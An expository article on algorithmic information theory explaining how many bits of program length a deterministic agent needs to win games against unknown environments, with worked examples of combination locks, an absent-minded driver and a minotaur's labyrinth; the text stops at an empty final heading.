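# How much information a deterministic agent needs to act well in an unknown environment

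## Agents, environments and the length of the shortest program

A deterministic agent is a program that takes everything that has happened so far as input and returns the next action, always choosing the same action for the same history. Its description complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that behaves that way. How short can such an agent be and still succeed in an unknown environment? This question belongs to algorithmic information theory, the branch of computer science that measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded the field independently in the 1960s, and Leonid Levin developed many of its tools in the 1970s.

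A program that picks a random action every turn fits in a line of code, and in many games it succeeds with decent probability. A deterministic agent can't choose at random, so its program has to produce the success that the random agent gets by luck. Computer scientists call replacing a random method with a deterministic one derandomisation, and much of what follows is about how many bits it adds to the program. Many of the theorems are by Samuel Epstein, who works with a model of agents that Marcus Hutter developed.

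### The game

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models an agent and its environment as two parties that take turns. In each cycle, the agent emits an action and the environment returns an observation. Either may base its move on the whole history of actions and observations so far. If both are computable, one can picture them as two computers joined by two tapes. Each computer writes on the tape that the other reads, and each also has a private work tape.

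Two deterministic parties can produce only one course of play. *An Information Theoretic Representation of Agent Dynamics as Set Intersections* (Epstein and Betke, 2011) illustrates this with two rounds of rock-paper-scissors. One player always plays rock. The other opens with paper and then copies the first player's opening move. Each strategy alone is compatible with nine games, one for each pair of moves by the opponent, but only one game is compatible with both, rock against paper followed by rock against rock.

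*Game Derandomization* (Epstein, 2024) mostly uses a simplified version, the win/no-halt game. On each turn, the agent names a natural number, and the environment either replies with a number or halts. The agent wins if the environment halts. It cannot lose outright, but the game can go on forever without a win. Many other goals can be expressed this way. For example, to test whether an agent can collect 100 points, the environment can keep score and halt when the score reaches 100.

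### Measuring length

The description complexity K(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, start with a string of 10,000 ones. A short loop prints it, and the only part of the loop that grows with the string is the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits (logarithms here are to base 2). The first 10,000 binary digits of π look random, but a program about as short prints them. A record of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no program that short, because there are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, and so fewer than one n-bit string in 2^k has a description more than k bits shorter than itself.

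Programs have to be self-delimiting, meaning the machine can tell from the bits alone where the program ends. Marking the end takes extra bits. A crude way to do it for a string of n bits is to write n ones, then a zero, then the string, for 2n + 1 bits in total. Encoding only the string's length this way, then writing the string itself, reduces the total to roughly n + 2 log n bits.

Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant. A Java program can run on a machine that accepts only LISP if it is preceded by a Java compiler written in LISP, and the compiler's length does not depend on the program. Because the constant can be large, "this agent has complexity 17" means very little. It is more useful to describe how K grows as the game gets longer or the environment more complicated.

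There is also no program that computes K. If there were, a program of some fixed size c could take a number m, find the first string with complexity at least m, and print it. The program and the number together take about 2 log m + c bits, which is less than m for large m. The string would then have a description shorter than m bits, contradicting its complexity of at least m. So we can exhibit a short agent, or prove that one exists, but no general procedure can confirm that a given agent is the shortest.

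K can also be defined for an agent, which is a function rather than a string. An agent's K is the length of the shortest program that returns the right output for every input. An agent that always plays rock has a tiny K. An agent that reads its moves off a stored list of 1,000 coin tosses has a K of about 1,000.

### Weighing all the programs at once

Most objects have many programs besides the shortest one. The universal distribution m counts every program that prints x, and each program of length L adds 2^(−L) to the weight m(x). Hutter (2007), in a short guide also called *Algorithmic Information Theory*, explains the closely related algorithmic probability as the chance that a universal computer prints x when it runs a randomly chosen program. Because no program is the beginning of another, the weights of all objects add up to at most 1.

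Suppose the shortest program for x has 10 bits, and another 1,024 programs of 20 bits also print it. The short program contributes 1/1,024. The long ones contribute 1/1,024 between them. So m(x) is 1/512, and minus its logarithm is 9, against a K of 10. The coding theorem is the general fact behind this near-match:

K(x) = −log m(x), up to a constant.

*Information Distance in Multiples* (2009) attributes the coding theorem to Levin. The programs that print an object x have a combined weight of at least 2^(−K(x)), because the shortest one alone contributes that much. The theorem also implies, more surprisingly, that an object cannot get a large weight purely from many long programs. If 2^900 different programs of 1,000 bits each print the same object, their combined weight is 2^(−100), so some program of about 100 bits must also print it.

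The proof builds that short program by running all possible programs in parallel and keeping a tally of the weight that each object has collected so far. Whenever the tally for some x passes 2^(−k), the procedure reserves a codeword of k + 1 bits for x. There are always enough codewords because the weights total at most 1. A fixed decoder can repeat the process and turn any codeword back into its object, so the codeword and decoder together form a program for x of length −log m(x) plus a constant.

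It follows that if a computable distribution P gives x the probability P(x), then K(x) is at most K(P) − log P(x), again up to a constant. Hutter's guide lists this bound among the basic properties of K. For example, an object that a simple random procedure produces one time in a thousand needs at most about 10 bits more than the procedure itself.

The last quantity is shared information, the number of bits by which knowing one object shortens the description of another. It is K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), where K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both. Two unrelated strings of 1,000 coin tosses share almost no information. If the second string copies the opening 500 tosses of the first and the rest are new, they share about 500 bits.

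If an environment plays a fixed list of 1,000 randomly chosen rock-paper-scissors moves, about 1,585 bits of information, and an agent beats every move, then the agent's moves determine the environment's. The two therefore share about 1,585 bits, and the agent's program can't be much shorter than that.

Shared information is symmetric, meaning that knowing x shortens the description of y by as much as knowing y shortens the description of x. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that this holds to within a constant only if one is careful about exactly what information is given. The plainest version has an unavoidable error on the order of the logarithm of the quantities involved. Most of the bounds on agents have an error of this size, and the standard phrase for it is "up to logarithmic precision". Epstein's bounds also include a term for halting information, which is how many bits shorter an object's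 description would be given a complete list of which programs halt.

### Flipping the coins in advance

An agent that chooses its actions by flipping coins can do all the flipping before the game starts. It draws an action for every history that could come up, writes the draws in a table, and looks up its actions during the game. Its chances stay the same because a history grows with every turn, so the same one never comes up twice in a game. Once the table is written, the agent is deterministic. A randomised agent is therefore equivalent to a probability distribution over deterministic agents. *The Outlier Theorem Revisited* (Epstein, 2022) uses the same identification more formally, treating a random function as a probability distribution over ordinary functions.

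For example, suppose an agent plays 0 or 1 in each of two rounds, flipping a fair coin both times, and receives a one-bit observation in between. It may have to act after any of five histories, the empty one at the start and the four combinations of first action and observation. That gives 2^5 = 32 tables, all equally likely. If the environment halts only when the agent plays 1 and then 0, the coin-flipping agent wins one game in four. Exactly eight of the 32 deterministic agents win, and they win every time.

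The randomised agent's chance of winning is the average of the chances of the deterministic agents in the lottery, so at least one of them does at least as well as it does. The same is true of expected scores, and it holds even if the environment is random. If the environment is deterministic, a deterministic agent can do better than the randomised one. In the example, the randomised agent has a one-in-four chance of winning, but an agent that uses any of the right quarter of the tables is certain to win.

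Derandomisation therefore doesn't reduce performance, but it can make the program longer. The coin-flipper is a few bits of code, and the winning table may be enormous. Most of the table can be dropped, because a win takes a finite number of moves and entries for histories that never occur don't matter. It is enough to store the winning moves, which takes roughly n + 2 log n bits for n moves of one bit each. In a long game that is still far more than the coin-flipper needs. The averaging argument gives no reason to expect a simpler winner, since it shows only that the winners together have a decent share of the probability.

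It matters here that a win is finite. Epstein's *Game Derandomization* also covers games in which the agent wins by surviving forever, and constructs one that a coin-flipper can win but no deterministic program can. The agent plays bits. The environment spends more and more time looking for short descriptions of what the agent has played, and ends the game once it finds one that is shorter than the bits themselves by more than a fixed margin d. A coin-flipper has a positive chance of surviving, since most random sequences never compress by much. But a deterministic program is itself a short description of everything it plays, so it eventually loses. Averaging still shows that some infinite table of moves survives, but no program computes that table.

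### A driver with no memory

Drawing the actions in advance relies on no history coming up twice, which can fail if the agent forgets. The standard example is Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's absent-minded driver. As *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025) sets out, exiting at the first junction, X, gives a payoff of 0, exiting at the second, Y, gives 4, and driving past both gives 1. The driver can't tell X from Y and doesn't remember having passed a junction.

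A deterministic driver must do the same thing at both junctions. Always exiting pays 0 and always continuing pays 1, so the best deterministic plan gets 1. The payoff of 4 is out of reach, because it takes one action at X and a different one at Y. Now let the driver flip a fresh coin at each junction and continue with probability q. The expected payoff is

4q(1 − q) + q² = 4q − 3q²,

which is highest at q = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. *The Absent-Minded Driver Problem Redux* (2017) reports the same figure.

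The coin helps only if the driver flips it again at each junction. A driver who flips once, before setting out, and sticks with the result is choosing at random between the two deterministic plans, so the expected payoff is at most 1. *Application of the EWL protocol to decision problems with imperfect recall* (2010) notes that randomising at each junction is strictly better here than any mixture of fixed plans. For an agent with full memory, the two methods are equivalent, which is why the averaging argument works there.

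*Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (2016) proves that a player who forgets things still has a deterministic best response to a fixed opponent, provided the player never passes through the same situation twice without being able to tell. The driver violates that condition. One bit of memory, recording whether the driver has already passed a junction, would fix this and let the driver collect 4 without a coin. Agents in Hutter's and Epstein's models see the full history, so they are never in the driver's position.

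### An easy upper bound

For an agent with full memory, then, how long can the shortest winner possibly have to be? If the environment q is deterministic and computable, and some sequence of actions makes it halt, there is an easy answer. Put the shortest program for q inside the agent. Before its first move, the agent tries out finite sequences of actions on this internal copy, one after another, until one of them makes the copy halt. Then it plays that sequence. The real environment is deterministic and gives the same responses as the copy, so it halts too. The search routine is the same for every q, which gives

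K(agent) ≤ K(q) + a constant.

Hutter makes the corresponding point for games with rewards. If the environment is known and deterministic, and there are finitely many actions, observations and rounds, one can find the best agent by "preanalyzing all behaviors". But he says the unrealistic assumption of a completely known environment has "trivialized everything".

The bound ignores running time and can be very loose. With ten possible actions and 50 rounds, there are 10^50 sequences to try, but K counts only the length of the program. To see how loose the bound can be, consider an environment that stores a billion random bits, outputs them one at a time, and halts if the agent ever plays 7. The bound is about a billion bits, yet the program "play 7" wins. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the bound is about right because an agent with a perfect record has to contain the whole list. How much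 of the environment an agent needs to contain varies enormously from case to case, and K(q) alone doesn't determine it.

### For every environment, or for all of them at once

An agent with a copy of the environment inside it is a strange candidate for success in an *unknown* environment. Part of the trouble is that the phrase covers two different claims:

- For every environment, there is a short agent that wins in it.
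- There is one short agent that wins in every environment.

The second claim implies the first, but not vice versa. Suppose two environments each allow a single guess at a bit, and one halts if the guess is 0, the other if it is 1. Each has a very short winning agent ("say 0" and "say 1"), so the first claim holds. The second fails because no deterministic agent, however long, wins in both. An agent that flips a coin wins half the time in each. Applying the averaging argument to each environment separately produces a different winner for each.

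Epstein's derandomisation theorems are of the first kind. For example, the results on games in *22 Examples of Solution Compression via Derandomization* (Epstein, 2022) bound the length of some deterministic agent that does well against a given environment. Whoever picks the agent can look at the environment first, but the agent starts with only what is in its program. On this reading, the program's length measures how much somebody would have to tell the agent in advance, and "unknown" means that anything it needs to know about the environment beforehand counts towards that length.

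Under the second claim, nobody can inspect the environment beforehand, so the agent has to learn as it plays or follow a strategy that works regardless. This can be easy. If an environment holds a secret number and permits unlimited guesses, an agent that counts 0, 1, 2 and so on succeeds in every environment of this type, and its program is very short. Hutter's AIXI, an uncomputable agent meant to do well across all computable environments, answers the second kind of question.

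A list of candidate environments is an intermediate case. Suppose the environment is one of N, all computable, deterministic and beatable, and a program of moderate length can generate the list. A single agent containing that program and the search routine then lacks only the position of the right entry, which takes about log N bits to specify. In the guessing example, N is 2, so the missing information is one bit.

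## A lock with a secret code

A combination lock is one of the simplest environments. It has a secret n-bit code, the agent's action is a guess at the code, and the agent wins if the guess is right. Suppose the lock jams after one wrong guess, so the agent gets a single try. An agent that guesses at random then wins with probability 2^(−n), about one in a million for n = 20.

A deterministic agent that opens this lock must already contain the code. Anyone who has the agent's program can run it with an empty history and look at its first action. That action is the code, so the agent's program plus a short instruction to run it once is a program that prints the code. Conversely, any program that prints the code becomes a winning agent if it sends its output to the lock. For the shortest winning agent, therefore,

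K(agent) = K(code), up to a constant.

If the code came from n coin tosses, it almost certainly contains about n bits of information. Storing a copy of the whole environment in the agent is as good as any other method here, because the code is essentially all there is to know about the lock.

No amount of computation makes up for the missing bits. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove something similar about machine learning in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They show that a predictor can beat Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs all programs by their length, only to the extent that the predictor's own code shares information with the data. They also stress that the number of missing bits depends on what the agent can already access. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but an agent with an internet connection can get it with a one-line command.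 Likewise, if the lock's code appears on page 212 of a book the agent can read, it needs only the page number.

### Trading bits for tries

If the agent can try as often as it likes and the lock signals each wrong guess, the agent can open every lock of this type by counting through the codes. But for n = 20 it may need 1,048,576 tries, and on average about half that.

An agent that stores some of the code's bits has fewer codes left to try, and each stored bit halves the search:

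| Bits of the 20-bit code stored in the agent | Most tries needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 |
| 5 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 32 |
| 20 | 1 |

For a typical code, a cleverer agent can't get a better exchange rate. The lock gives the same reply to every wrong guess, so anyone with the agent's program can imitate a lock that keeps saying "no" and write down the guesses in order. If the agent opens the real lock on try number T, then its program and the number T together determine the code. Up to logarithmic precision,

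K(agent) + log T ≥ K(code).

The argument depends on a wrong guess revealing only that it is wrong. If the lock also showed whether the guess was too high or too low, a tiny agent could get the missing bits from that feedback. It could halve the range of possible codes with each guess and open the 20-bit lock within 21 tries.

The inequality also allows a fast search when the code is simple. Levin (1984), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, measures the difficulty of finding an object as the smallest sum, over all programs that print it, of the program's length and the logarithm of its running time. If a 30-bit program prints a 1,000-bit code in about 1,000 steps, the sum is about 40, and a search that tries candidates in order of this measure finds the code after roughly 2^40 steps. Counting through the codes would take up to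 2^1,000 tries. Levin shows that this search is the fastest method, within a constant factor, for any problem whose proposed solutions can be checked. The constant can be huge, though, because it doubles with every bit in the program of the best specialised method.

### When many codes open the lock

If the agent again has a single try, but the lock accepts any code in some set D, a random guess has a better chance of opening it. Can a deterministic agent that opens the lock also be shorter?

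For some sets the answer is obvious. If a 1,000-bit lock checks only the first ten bits, the agent can store those ten and fill the rest with zeros. But D could be a thousandth of all 1,000-bit strings, scattered with no visible pattern. Each string might be complicated, and the whole set might take an astronomical number of bits to describe. The coding theorem doesn't settle this, because it concerns the weight of a single object, and a set can have a large weight because it has very many members of small weight.

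Epstein and Levin (2011), in *Sets Have Simple Members*, prove that this hardly ever causes trouble. Write m(D) for the combined weight of the members of D under the universal distribution. Then, up to logarithmic precision, the simplest member x of a finite set D satisfies

K(x) ≤ −log m(D) + I(D;H).

The last term, D's halting information, is small for most sets. When it is small, nearly all of D's weight could be on its simplest member. In *Occam Bound on Lowest Complexity of Elements*, Levin (2014) gives a later version of the proof and credits the central idea to Epstein, who has since extended the theorem from single guesses to whole interactions.

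Suppose a simple random procedure P opens the lock with probability p. Then m(D) is at least p × 2^(−K(P)), up to a constant factor, and some deterministic agent of about K(P) − log p + I(D;H) bits opens it every time. Raising a one-in-a-thousand chance to certainty takes about ten extra bits.

The K-SAT logic puzzle works the same way. The task is to set n variables to true or false so that all m clauses hold. Each clause lists k variables or negated variables, and it holds if at least one of them is true. Like the lock with one code, some puzzles have a single solution that can't be compressed below n bits. But Epstein shows that if each clause shares variables with at most 2^k/e − 1 others, some solution has complexity of at most K(n) + 2em/2^k plus the puzzle's halting information, again up to logarithmic precision. With 5,000 variables and 1,000 clauses of ten variables each, the 2em/2^k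 term is about 5 bits, while writing out an arbitrary solution takes 5,000 bits.

Epstein and Levin were thinking about inference, where D is the set of hypotheses that fit some observations. Under Occam's razor, we choose the simplest hypothesis in D. The theorem shows that the more complicated ones can't together be far more probable unless D has a lot of halting information.

### A short list that hits almost every lock

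The proof is easiest to see if a locksmith rolls dice for each of the 2^1,000 possible codes, giving each one a 1/1,000 chance of being accepted by the lock. The chance that the lock rejects all of the first 10,000 codes in counting order is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. So the lock almost certainly accepts at least one of them, and describing that code as "number i in counting order" takes 14 bits for i and a few more for the code's length, 1,000.

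A locksmith who knew about this agent could build a lock that rejects all the low numbers. The agent then needs a different list, and the proof finds one by choosing it at random. Epstein (2019), in *The EL Theorem*, sets it out as follows. Suppose that the locksmith draws the lock from a probability distribution Q over locks, and that a random guess opens it with probability at least γ. Draw a list of β/γ codes at random. The chance that a particular lock rejects them all is at most

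(1 − γ)^(β/γ) ≤ e^(−β).

Since this holds for each lock, it also holds on average over Q. At least one list must do as well as the average, so there is a list for which a lock drawn from Q rejects every code on it with probability at most e^(−β). With γ = 1/1,000 and β = 20, a list of 20,000 codes fails with probability at most about two in a billion.

The list doesn't need to be stored, because a program that knows Q, β and γ can go through possible lists and stop at the first one that is good enough. Specifying a code on the list therefore requires only Q, the two parameters and the code's position, which takes log(1/γ) + log β bits. The first term is the −log p from before.

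The locks that the list misses have a combined probability of at most e^(−β) under Q, and a program can enumerate them, so each has a description about 1.44β bits shorter than its probability under Q implies. A lock that is typical of Q has no such short description, so the list must hit it. The argument therefore works for every lock that is typical of some simple distribution, even if the lock itself is very complex. Kolmogorov called such objects stochastic.

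This covers guesses from a computable distribution. The universal distribution isn't computable, and its weights can only be approximated from below. A set that looks light may later turn out to be heavy, so the list has to grow while the computation runs. *Game arguments in computability theory and algorithmic information theory* (Muchnik, Shen and Vyugin, 2012) handles this with a game. Alice puts weights on codes. She can raise a weight but never lower it, and the total may not exceed 1. Bob can mark up to a fixed number of codes. He can also mark sets, as long as their total probability under Q stays below some small δ. Bob wins if, for every set whose codes together weigh more than 2^(−k), he has marked either the set or one of its codes.

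Bob can play at random. Whenever Alice adds weight ε to a code, he marks that code with probability c × 2^k × ε, where c is a constant. He also marks any set that becomes heavy without containing a marked code, which happens to a given set with probability at most e^(−c). The expected number of marked codes is at most c × 2^k. So for a suitable c, Bob has some chance of winning against any strategy of Alice's. The game is finite and both players see everything, so one of them has a deterministic strategy that always wins. Alice can't have one, since Bob's random play might beat it, so Bob does. Muchnik and colleagues then let Alice's weights be the growing approximations to the universal distribution. Bob marks few codes, so each marked code has a short description, and every heavy set that is typical of Q contains a marked code.

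### A lock that only a coin-flipper opens

Some sets are not typical members of any simple distribution, and for them the short agent may not exist. One example is a lock that opens only to n-bit strings with plain complexity of at least n − 1. Plain complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string, when programs don't have to be self-delimiting. Fewer than half of all n-bit strings have lower complexity than this, so a random guess opens the lock more than half the time. But a deterministic agent that opens the lock has to contain an accepted code, and every accepted code is nearly incompressible, so the agent needs about n bits.

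Here −log m(D) is only about one bit plus the number of bits needed to describe n, so the halting term has to make up the difference. Given a complete list of which programs halt, one could run all the halting programs shorter than n − 1 bits, cross off every n-bit string they print, and be left with D. With the list, then, describing D takes no more bits than describing n. Without the list, it takes about n bits, because D's first member is incompressible and can be read off from D. The halting term is therefore about n bits, and the theorem's bound is nearly exact.

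The gap between the two agents widens when they can retry. For n = 1,000, an agent that flips coins needs fewer than two tries on average. For any reasonable programming language, the counting agent fails for well over 2^900 tries, because the codes it reaches early can all be described briefly by their position in the count. Levin writes in *Forbidden Information* that "Algorithms fail, but a set of dice does a perfect job!" at a similar task, producing strings that nobody can compress to half their length.

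A set can also have only complex members simply because they were chosen at random. If the locksmith accepts just eight codes, all chosen by coin tosses, then each is complex, but D is light and contains a lot of information about every one of them. Levin's *Occam Bound* paper shows that if all members of D are complex, then D must share a lot of information with each of them, or with the halting problem, or some with both. For example, a lock might demand 600 fixed random bits followed by any 400 that leave the whole string incompressible. The agent then needs about 1,000 bits, with the first 600 counted in −log m(D) and the other 400 in the halting term.

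Epstein's proof that halting information measures this uses Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. If all programs run in parallel, the combined weight of those that have halted rises towards Ω. When the shortest program for D halts, some number k of Ω's leading binary digits are already final. Those k digits are enough to define a distribution of which D is typical. If k is small, that distribution is simple and the random-list argument applies. If k is large, a list of halting programs provides the digits with almost no extra information. This shortens the description of D by about k bits, so the halting information is at least about k.

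The incompressible lock would have to recognise incompressible strings, and no program does that for all n. A practical version might test each guess by running the short programs for a million steps each to see whether any of them outputs it. But the set of strings that pass this test has a short description, so it has a simple member, which an agent can find by running the same test on one string after another until one passes. This agent needs few bits, but its search could take very long. Levin's 1984 paper lists a version of this problem among those that are easy with randomness but seem hard for deterministic algorithms.

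### Where halting information could come from

The locksmith could also try to obtain a list of accepted codes in some other way. Conservation laws limit what this can achieve. The basic law is that processing an object by a computer program can't increase the information it shares with anything else, except by about the length of the program. Levin puts it this way: "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!" For halting information, Epstein proves that if a program f turns a blueprint a into a lock f(a), then

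I(f(a);H) ≤ I(a;H) + K(f), up to a constant.

Randomness hardly helps, because a randomised computation raises shared information by d bits with probability at most about 2^(−d) (Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, 2001, *Algorithmic Statistics*). A locksmith who rolls dice therefore has a chance of at most about 2^(−100) of making a lock with 100 bits of halting information.

These laws depend on defining shared information correctly. Under Kolmogorov's original 1965 definition, they fail even when the processing only cuts a string in half. Levin announced the laws for infinite sequences in 1974 without proofs, and *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (2019) contains full proofs.

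They also assume that the computation finishes. *Randomness Conservation over Algorithms* (2013) considers procedures that may revise their output forever, and shows that these can break conservation, but only for strings with a lot of halting information. For example, a locksmith could run all the short programs forever and cross off each n-bit string that one of them prints. The table of accepted codes would eventually be correct, but the time this takes grows faster than any computable function of n, and no one could tell when the table had become correct.

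These results are about computations and coin tosses, so concluding that a physical lock has little halting information requires an assumption about physics. Levin assumes the Independence Postulate. Suppose an n-bit mathematical statement defines a sequence X, and k bits of directions, such as an internet address, locate a sequence Y in the physical world. Under the postulate, X and Y share less than k + n + c bits of information, for some small constant c. The halting list has a short definition, so a lock that one can find with short directions should contain almost no halting information. The information needed to replace a lucky guess with a certain one is then just −log p plus the description of the guesser.

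The k in the bound accounts for selection. If someone makes a million locks by rolling dice, one of them may well have 20 bits of halting information by chance, but specifying which one takes about 20 bits.

The Independence Postulate resembles the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that physical processes can compute only what a computer program can. Levin argues that the postulate is more useful, because every finite sequence can be computed by some program, so the thesis excludes none of them. For example, the incompressible lock has a finite list of codes for any fixed n, so some program prints that list. The Church–Turing thesis therefore doesn't exclude the lock, but the Independence Postulate does.

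Levin's own main application is a lock that even a randomised program is very unlikely to open. The lock accepts any table that answers every n-bit statement of arithmetic with yes or no and agrees with whatever the standard axioms, Peano arithmetic, prove or refute. Many tables qualify, since the axioms leave some statements open. But Levin proves that every acceptable table contains almost n bits of information about one particular sequence, and that no randomised program produces such a table with probability much above 2^(−n). Under the postulate, mathematicians can't settle every clear question by recognising new axioms as they go along, as Kurt Gödel, who proved that these axioms are incomplete, thought they might. *Outliers, Dynamics, and the Independence Postulate* (2022) applies the postulate to an entire mathematical library with a short physical address, which would have negligible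 information about the sequence of all arithmetical truths.

The case for the postulate is inductive. Scientists explain complicated processes by reducing them to simpler ones, and the reductions use deterministic rules and chance, neither of which increases information about a fixed target. If some complicated process produced halting information without limit, so would some elementary process that has no further explanation. Levin concedes that nobody can rule out such a source. He compares the postulate to the impossibility of generating power from uniform heat and calls it "an unprovable postulate, supported by proven arguments". *Zermelo-Fraenkel Axioms, Internal Classes, External Sets* (Levin, 2022) proposes adopting it as an axiom in the foundations of mathematics.

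The papers on the set theorem therefore go beyond the theorem when they remark that there is no way to generate a set with significant halting information. The remark follows from the conservation laws for computers and dice, apart from very improbable outcomes, but it depends on the postulate for everything else in nature. Even the improbable outcomes are a problem for the remark under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch. If someone measures the spins of enough electrons, a few branches will contain a long stretch of the halting list.

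## A blindfolded walker in a labyrinth

A lock only checks guesses, but most environments change as the agent acts, and some work against it. In *Game Derandomization*, Epstein illustrates this with a labyrinth on Crete, where a minotaur leads a blindfolded hero through small rooms connected by long corridors. The hero wants to reach the one room with a ladder to the outside. In each room, the minotaur tells him how many doors there are, counting the one he came in by. The hero names a number, and the minotaur takes him through the door with that number.

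The minotaur tries to trick the hero by renumbering the doors. It can do this on every turn, and the numbering can depend on everything the hero has said so far, so door 2 may lead somewhere different each time he returns to the same room. The game lasts a fixed, very large number of turns, and the hero wins if he is in the room with the ladder at the end.

A deterministic hero could store a full list of winning numbers, or a map of the labyrinth and a copy of the minotaur's program, but either might be enormous. Epstein shows that there is usually a winning hero who stores far less. The argument starts with a hero who picks his numbers at random.

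### Why the minotaur can't disturb a random walk

The minotaur must number the doors before the hero speaks, and each door has exactly one number. If the hero picks uniformly at random among the three numbers, he has a one-in-three chance of going through each door, however the doors are numbered. Knowing the hero's past moves doesn't help the minotaur, because the hero's next number is independent of them. The hero therefore performs an ordinary random walk, just as he would with no minotaur.

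Suppose the labyrinth has 1,000 corridors with a door at each end, making 2,000 doors, and four of them are in the goal room. To see how often a random walker is in that room, picture one person standing at each door. On every turn, they all walk to the other end of their corridors. Every door then has one person at it again, so the goal room always holds four of the 2,000 people. A random walk preserves these proportions on average, and if it goes on long enough, it approaches them from any starting room. The hero's chance of ending in the goal room is then close to 4/2,000, or 1 in 500. With c corridors and d doors in the goal room, it is close to d/(2c).

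This needs a condition that the story leaves out, though Epstein includes it in *22 Examples*. If the rooms form a square grid, for example, one can colour them like a chessboard, so that every corridor joins a black room to a white one. The hero changes colour with each move. After an even number of turns he is back on his starting colour, and if the goal room has the other colour, nobody can win. The labyrinth must not allow such a colouring. (When the colours do match, the hero's chance doubles to 1 in 250.)

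Renumbering the doors changes which sequences of numbers lead to the ladder, but can't change their combined probability under random play. About 1 in 500 of the random hero's possible games end at the ladder, however clever the minotaur is.

### From a lucky hero to a certain one

Epstein's game derandomisation theorem applies to any win/no-halt game with a deterministic environment. If a randomised agent p wins against the environment q with probability w, then some deterministic agent wins against q with

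K(agent) ≤ K(p) − log w + I((p,q);H), to logarithmic precision.

The last term is the halting information of p and q taken together. In the labyrinth, q is the minotaur and the map. The random hero's program has a small fixed length, and −log(1/500) is about 9. So a deterministic hero whose program is about 9 bits long, plus a constant and the halting information, reaches the ladder every time.

The minotaur's complexity doesn't appear in the bound. Even if the minotaur uses a billion stored coin tosses to choose its numberings, the hero still needs only about 9 bits, because coin tosses have almost no halting information.

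The proof first encodes each deterministic agent as an infinite binary sequence. It numbers all the possible histories, so that the agent becomes an infinite list of actions, one for each history, and then writes each action in bits with a mark at its end. A randomised agent becomes a probability distribution over such sequences.

A win takes finitely many moves, so it depends on a finite part of the list. Given p, q and a rough value of w, a program can simulate possible games and collect beginnings of lists, each long enough to guarantee a win. It stops once the collection, G, accounts for, say, a quarter of the probability w. This always happens after a finite time, so G is a finite set of strings.

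The set theorem for locks has a version for beginnings of sequences. Write M(G) for the chance that a universal computer, fed random bits, prints something that starts with a member of G. Up to logarithmic precision, there is a string y that starts with a member of G and satisfies

K(y) ≤ −log M(G) + I(G;H).

The universal computer can imitate the distribution p using a program of K(p) bits, so M(G) is at least about 2^(−K(p)) × w. A program can compute G from p, q and the rough value of w, so by the conservation law G can't have much more halting information than the pair (p,q). Substituting both facts gives the theorem. The string y contains all the entries the agent needs to win.

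The argument uses only a finite part of the environment, so it also works for environments that no program computes. The minotaur could roll dice for every possible history before the game and record the numberings in an infinite table. This table would almost certainly be uncomputable, but its halting information would be close to zero. G depends on only a finite piece of the table, and that piece has little more halting information than the whole. Epstein concludes that the environment's computability matters little to these bounds compared with its halting information.

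### How seriously to take the 9 bits

Like any single value of K, 9 bits means little by itself. Epstein's summary of the result gives the hero log(c/d) bits, which is 8 in this example, because the error term absorbs the factor of 2 in d/2c.

The logarithmic terms also matter at this scale. In *The Outlier Theorem Revisited*, Epstein proves an earlier version of the theorem with a list of randomly drawn agents, much like the list of codes for the lock. For the labyrinth, the list could hold 10,000 deterministic heroes drawn from the random one. A given minotaur defeats all of them with probability (499/500)^10,000, about two in a billion. Picking the right hero from the list takes a little over 13 bits. The 1-in-500 odds account for about 9 of these bits and the safety margin for the other 4. The total must also include the program that generates the list, which in any ordinary language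 would be far longer than 13 bits.

Doubling the number of corridors adds only one bit to the information the hero needs. If a hero who chose at random had a 2^(−1,000) chance of success, a deterministic hero would need about 1,000 bits.

A counting argument shows that this growth is unavoidable. Suppose the minotaur shuffles the numbers at random, using a separate shuffle drawn in advance for every history. Any fixed deterministic hero then performs a random walk too, and has a 1-in-500 chance of ending at the ladder. Fewer than 64 heroes have programs shorter than 6 bits, so the chance that any of them wins is below 64/500, or about 13%. In general, beating a typical shuffling minotaur takes at least log(c/d) bits minus a few. This lower bound has no hidden constants.

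### If any visit to the ladder counts

Epstein's calculation counts only the hero's position at the end of the game, so passing through the goal room earlier is worth nothing. But a hero who bumped into a ladder would presumably climb it. If the game instead stops as soon as he enters the goal room, the 9 bits disappear, because a random walk in a finite connected labyrinth eventually visits every room with probability 1, which makes −log w zero. The chessboard problem also disappears.

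*22 Examples* also includes a game that rewards speed, in which the walker must visit every room and receives a penalty of one per turn. Uriel Feige proved that a random walk through n rooms takes at most about (4/27)n³ turns on average to visit them all. At least half of all random walks must finish within twice that many turns, because otherwise the slow ones would push the average above Feige's bound. Turning a one-in-two chance into certainty takes one bit of information. Epstein therefore obtains a deterministic walker who visits every room within about (8/27)n³ turns, or roughly 300,000 turns for 100 rooms. The walker's complexity is bounded by the halting information alone, to logarithmic precision.

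So the walker in the original story needs information in order to be in one particular room at one particular moment. Adding corridors to the labyrinth makes that coincidence rarer, but finding the ladder takes only more walking, not more bits.

In other games on networks, the information a deterministic walker needs does grow with the size of the network. In one of Epstein's examples, every room looks the same from the inside and the outside, as on a ring, and the walker has to be back at the start after a set, even number of turns. After that many turns, a random walker is at least as likely to be in the starting room as in any other, so with n rooms it is there with probability at least 1/n. A deterministic walker needs about log n bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 rooms, even if the walk is too short to mix.

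In another example, the player tries to find the smallest set of connections whose removal splits a network of n points in two. On each turn, the player names a number, the environment translates it into a connection, and the two points at its ends merge. When only two points remain, the player wins if the connections between them form such a set. Random play is Karger's algorithm, which succeeds with probability of order 1/n². A deterministic player therefore needs about 2 log n bits of information, even if the environment keeps changing the numbering.

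### No hero beats every minotaur

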